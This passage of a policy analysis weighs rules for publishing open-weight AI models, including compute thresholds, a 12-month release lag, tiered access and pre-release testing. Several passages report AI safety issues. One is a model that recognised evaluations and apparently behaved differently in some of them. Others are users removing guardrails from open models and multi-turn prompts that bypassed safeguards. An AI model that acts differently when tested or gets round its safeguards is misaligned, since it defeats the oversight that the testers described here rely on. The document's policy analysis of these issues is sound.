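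The trouble is that training keeps getting more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then:

*operations needed after t years = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>t</sup>*

A developer could match the ability of a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. Regulators could cut the threshold by two thirds every year, but it would then also cover much weaker models that are older and less efficiently trained. Distillation makes operation counts even less reliable, since a small training run can copy abilities from a model that needed a very large training run.

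More computing power can also improve a model's answers after training. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that two of its models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they used more computing power while answering. A user with enough chips can therefore get better performance from a model than its training compute suggests.

Size is no better as a measure. China's draft restricts models with at least two trillion parameters. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) ranks it above every other American open model. Users can run it on two Apple desktop computers, without a data centre.

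Efficiency gains weaken a compute limit meant to prevent misuse more than one meant to preserve leverage. They can let developers train models with dangerous abilities while staying under the limit. Leverage depends on the gap between hosted and open models, and closed developers can use the same efficient methods with far more computing. Under a fixed limit, the best hosted model could therefore keep pulling ahead of the open models that members publish. But a developer outside the agreement could ignore the limit. The rule would also keep well-funded challengers, who are most able to compete with the leading hosts, from publishing models above the limit. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which models need testing than which ones developers may publish.

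### Release after a fixed lag

A moving rule would let a developer publish a model once a set number of months had passed since the best closed models reached the same level of capability. Suppose the delay is 12 months, the leading provider launches a better hosted model every six months, and developers publish each model as soon as the rule allows.

| Date | Best model for members | Best model anyone can download |
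|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A | A model from January 2026 |
| July 2027 | B | A model from July 2026 |
| January 2028 | C | A |
| July 2028 | D | B |
| January 2029 | E | C |

Non-members still get every model, but a year after members do. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI measured, a one-year lead equals about 14 points on its index. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points.

Whether that lead is enough depends on what the state does with AI. Suppose that access to the newest hosted model is worth 100 to a state, and that a free model is worth 2.5 less for every month it lags. The shortest delay that makes the bargain worth joining is:

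*shortest delay = cost of obligations ÷ value lost per month of lag*

With obligations of 20, the break-even delay is eight months. A 12-month delay makes the free model worth 70, so the state gains 30 from access and joins. A ministry with simpler needs might lose only 1 per month of delay, so it would join only if the delay exceeded 20 months.

The lead also depends on continued progress. If the provider launched nothing better for a year, non-members would catch up completely. Negotiators would have to agree on how to measure the lag.

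The rule fails if a developer not bound by it publishes sooner. If a Chinese open model is seven months behind, that free substitute is worth 82.5 and the state gains only 17.5 by joining, so it refuses. American developers would have to wait another five months to publish an equally good model. A matching clause, similar to the moving exemption in the diffusion rule, would let them publish at once, which would protect their share of users but would not restore the leverage.

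The rule gives sellers market power somewhat like a very short patent does, with each advantage expiring after a year. If a company values hosted access at $100,000 and the free model loses value at the same rate, the seller can charge up to $30,000 with a 12-month lag, compared with $15,000 with a six-month lag. But a challenger that caught up with the leaders would also have to wait a year to publish, even though its free model would push prices down the most.

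Meta already does something similar by choice. In August 2026 it promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). It released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after launching the stronger Muse Wonder as a hosted model. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said it generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

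However, a company's habit gives non-members no right to its models. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A rule that permits publication after 12 months but does not require it gives non-members no right either, since a developer may keep its model closed for good. If the delay is supposed to share benefits with everyone, the agreement has to require publication.

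A year's wait also does not make a dangerous model safe, so the moving rule needs a separate danger threshold.

### Early access for defenders

Under this rule, the developer first gives a model to defenders of important systems, then publishes it after they have had time to prepare. Meta's framework includes the first step. If a model reaches the threshold for hacking, Meta will study whether it helps attackers or defenders more. It will also consider giving access to selected defenders, such as large software companies, widely used open-source projects and security services.

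How long the head start should be depends on the danger. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, though its customers may take months to install the update. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid programme that Amodei cites in the Anthropic statement. Defender-first release is therefore much better suited to hacking risks than to biological ones. In Commey's model, its value also depends on how quickly defenders can put an AI model to use.

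A provider that can offer only a short head start has little to bargain with. At 2.5 a month, three months of early access is worth 7.5, which outweighs the burden of a duty to report accidents but not that of a limit on a state's own AI programme. The provider could reserve early access for hospitals and power companies in member states, but this would be a poor source of leverage. Countries use much of the same software, so an attack can spread to members from an unprotected hospital network in a non-member state.

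A comparable release by an outsider would end the defenders' head start early. The rule does little to strengthen hosted models permanently, because everyone eventually gets the weights. Still, whoever selects the defenders gives those companies a few months' advantage over their competitors, and large software companies are the obvious first choices.

### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and the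 centre accepts that most of the world might have no access to them.

Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model meets a stated standard. The centre also wants institutes in different countries to align their tests.

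The comparison with medical data is limited because a leak of patient records harms those patients, while a leak of a model's weights makes the model available to everybody. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. If each of 50 institutions had the 3 per cent yearly chance of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 78 per cent. Sandboxes avoid most of this risk but, like hosted access, leave the user dependent on the host.

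The centre does not discuss access bargains, but its middle tier would fit one well. A provider could offer verified downloads only to institutions in member states. Unlike ordinary customers of a hosted service, members could then keep working through a cutoff and adapt the model to their own languages. The offer would lose its value if an outsider published a similar model. The offer's effect on competition would depend on who did the vetting, because a leading company could refuse credentials to researchers who might become competitors.

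### Testing every capable model

Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks testers should find out, rather than assume, whether openness makes a particular model more dangerous and whether safeguards can reduce that danger.

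A testing requirement can stop a release only if it sets a threshold, and Amodei's statement does not set one. A pass mark based on danger would protect the access offer no better than a danger threshold does. A testing requirement is fairer to competitors than a ban on open models, provided the tests are affordable and the exemption covers small developers.

Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks because an epidemic would threaten it too. Without China's cooperation, the tests would still prevent a dangerous American release, but not a Chinese one.

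Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had previously tested. Meta later found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Nobody can recall an open model that passed by mistake, so testers should require a wider safety margin for open models than for hosted ones.

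### Open release with safeguards

Developers would not need to withhold dangerous models if nobody could remove the safeguards. So far, users routinely remove them. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of open models on Hugging Face whose guardrails users had deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. The Centre for Future Generations adds that users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

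Researchers are working on several stronger methods:

- Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model keep its safeguards when somebody trains it further.
- Unlearning tries to erase dangerous knowledge while preserving useful abilities.
- Parameter-level encryption would let only people with a key modify the model.

The centre called all three early-stage in July 2025. Critics say the first two either make models less useful or fail against determined attackers. Amodei also mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer. None of this shows that a safeguard on a frontier open model can withstand a skilled attacker with time and computing power.

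Meta's releases in 2026 show how much it matters whether safeguards count when judging a model's risk. In April, Meta cleared Muse Spark for use in the Meta AI app, where the protections included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring suspicious users over time. Refusal training can remain in published weights, but Meta cannot monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. Clearing the model for the app was therefore no evidence that its weights were safe to publish.

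The model in the app refused or answered safely 98 per cent of the time on one test of biological requests. But on a broader test of disallowed content, attackers who adapted their prompts over several turns bypassed the underlying model's safeguards 45 per cent of the time, without changing any weights.

Meta's framework requires testers of open releases to consider attackers who can train the model further. In October, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, reported strong safeguards and concluded that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement gives no figures for how well those safeguards survive retraining. Until such figures are public, other governments can rely only on Meta's own judgment that the model was safe to release openly, even though Meta rated the same family of models high-risk in the spring.

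Safeguards do not preserve the leverage of an access bargain either, because a ministry with no wish to misuse a model can use a well-protected open one as an excellent free substitute for the access on offer. The advantage of safeguards is that they leave competition intact.

### Combining the rules

| Rule | Does hosted access stay clearly better? | Does it survive an outsider's release? | Does it limit market power? |
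|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Only if the useful models are also dangerous | No for leverage, partly for safety | Partly |
| Compute threshold | Yes, while hosts use much more computing | No | For small developers only |
| 12-month lag | Yes, while hosted models improve | Only if the outsider lags by more | Yes, after a year |
| Defenders first | For a few months | No | Mostly |
| Tiered release | Yes, if members get the middle tier | No | Depends on who checks credentials |
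| Universal testing | No | Only if it is global | Yes, if tests are affordable |
| Safeguards | No | They protect only the models that have them | Yes |

No American rule can preserve leverage against a strong Chinese open model, so the rules differ mainly in how much harm they do when such a model appears. A rule whose limit changes over time, with a clause letting developers match rival open releases, would at least let American developers respond.

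Several of the rules work better together. They could require testing for models above a compute threshold and for smaller models that score unusually well. Testers would examine each model with its safeguards removed, and developers would withhold any that crossed a fixed danger threshold. Models below that threshold could follow the 12-month rule, with a matching clause and a duty to publish at the end. Harmless models would then be scarce for a year at most, which is easier to defend than indefinite scarcity.

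Under this combination, people outside the bargain would still have to wait 12 months for harmless models, solely to give governments a reason to sign. If chips or money can attract members instead, negotiators could drop the delay and keep only the tests and the danger threshold.

### Checks before release

Members would notice a forbidden release at once, but by the time inspectors had downloaded the file, other people would have too. A penalty could still follow, but any check meant to prevent harm has to happen before release.

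Developers do not always publish their assessments before they release a model. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. Meta's later framework commits it to publishing a report with each major release. But when Meta released Muse Spark Open, it pointed readers to results in a shorter model card and said the full evaluation report would follow soon. Outsiders therefore couldn't read the complete evidence until it was too late to object to the release.

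A stricter procedure might work as follows:

1. A developer registers any training run above the compute threshold before it starts.
2. At least 90 days before publication, it gives independent testers access to the finished model on its own secure machines.
3. The testers also examine a version trained to be as dangerous as possible, since somebody will probably make one after release.
4. They record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
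5. If the model passes, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash to confirm that it is the one the testers approved.

Testing on the developer's machines reduces the risk of a leak. The third step matters because no institute could test the hundreds of altered versions that may follow a popular release. The hash would reveal a last-minute substitution only after publication. Requiring a large deposit, which the developer would lose if it made a substitution, could discourage this.

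Other breaches would be much harder to detect. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a company had privately handed weights to a friendly government, or whether an employee had leaked a model on purpose. They might also miss a distilled model the developer had trained below the registration threshold. Under the 12-month rule, a leader could keep its best model secret so that outsiders underestimated the frontier, so the testing body would need to know about unreleased models as well as published ones.

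The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors handle their best models. Each could instead run the agreed tests through its own institute and share the results, and the other could repeat the tests once the model was available. Neither country yet has the pre-release check this would require, because China's draft would grant open releases an automatic licence and the American review excludes open-weight models.
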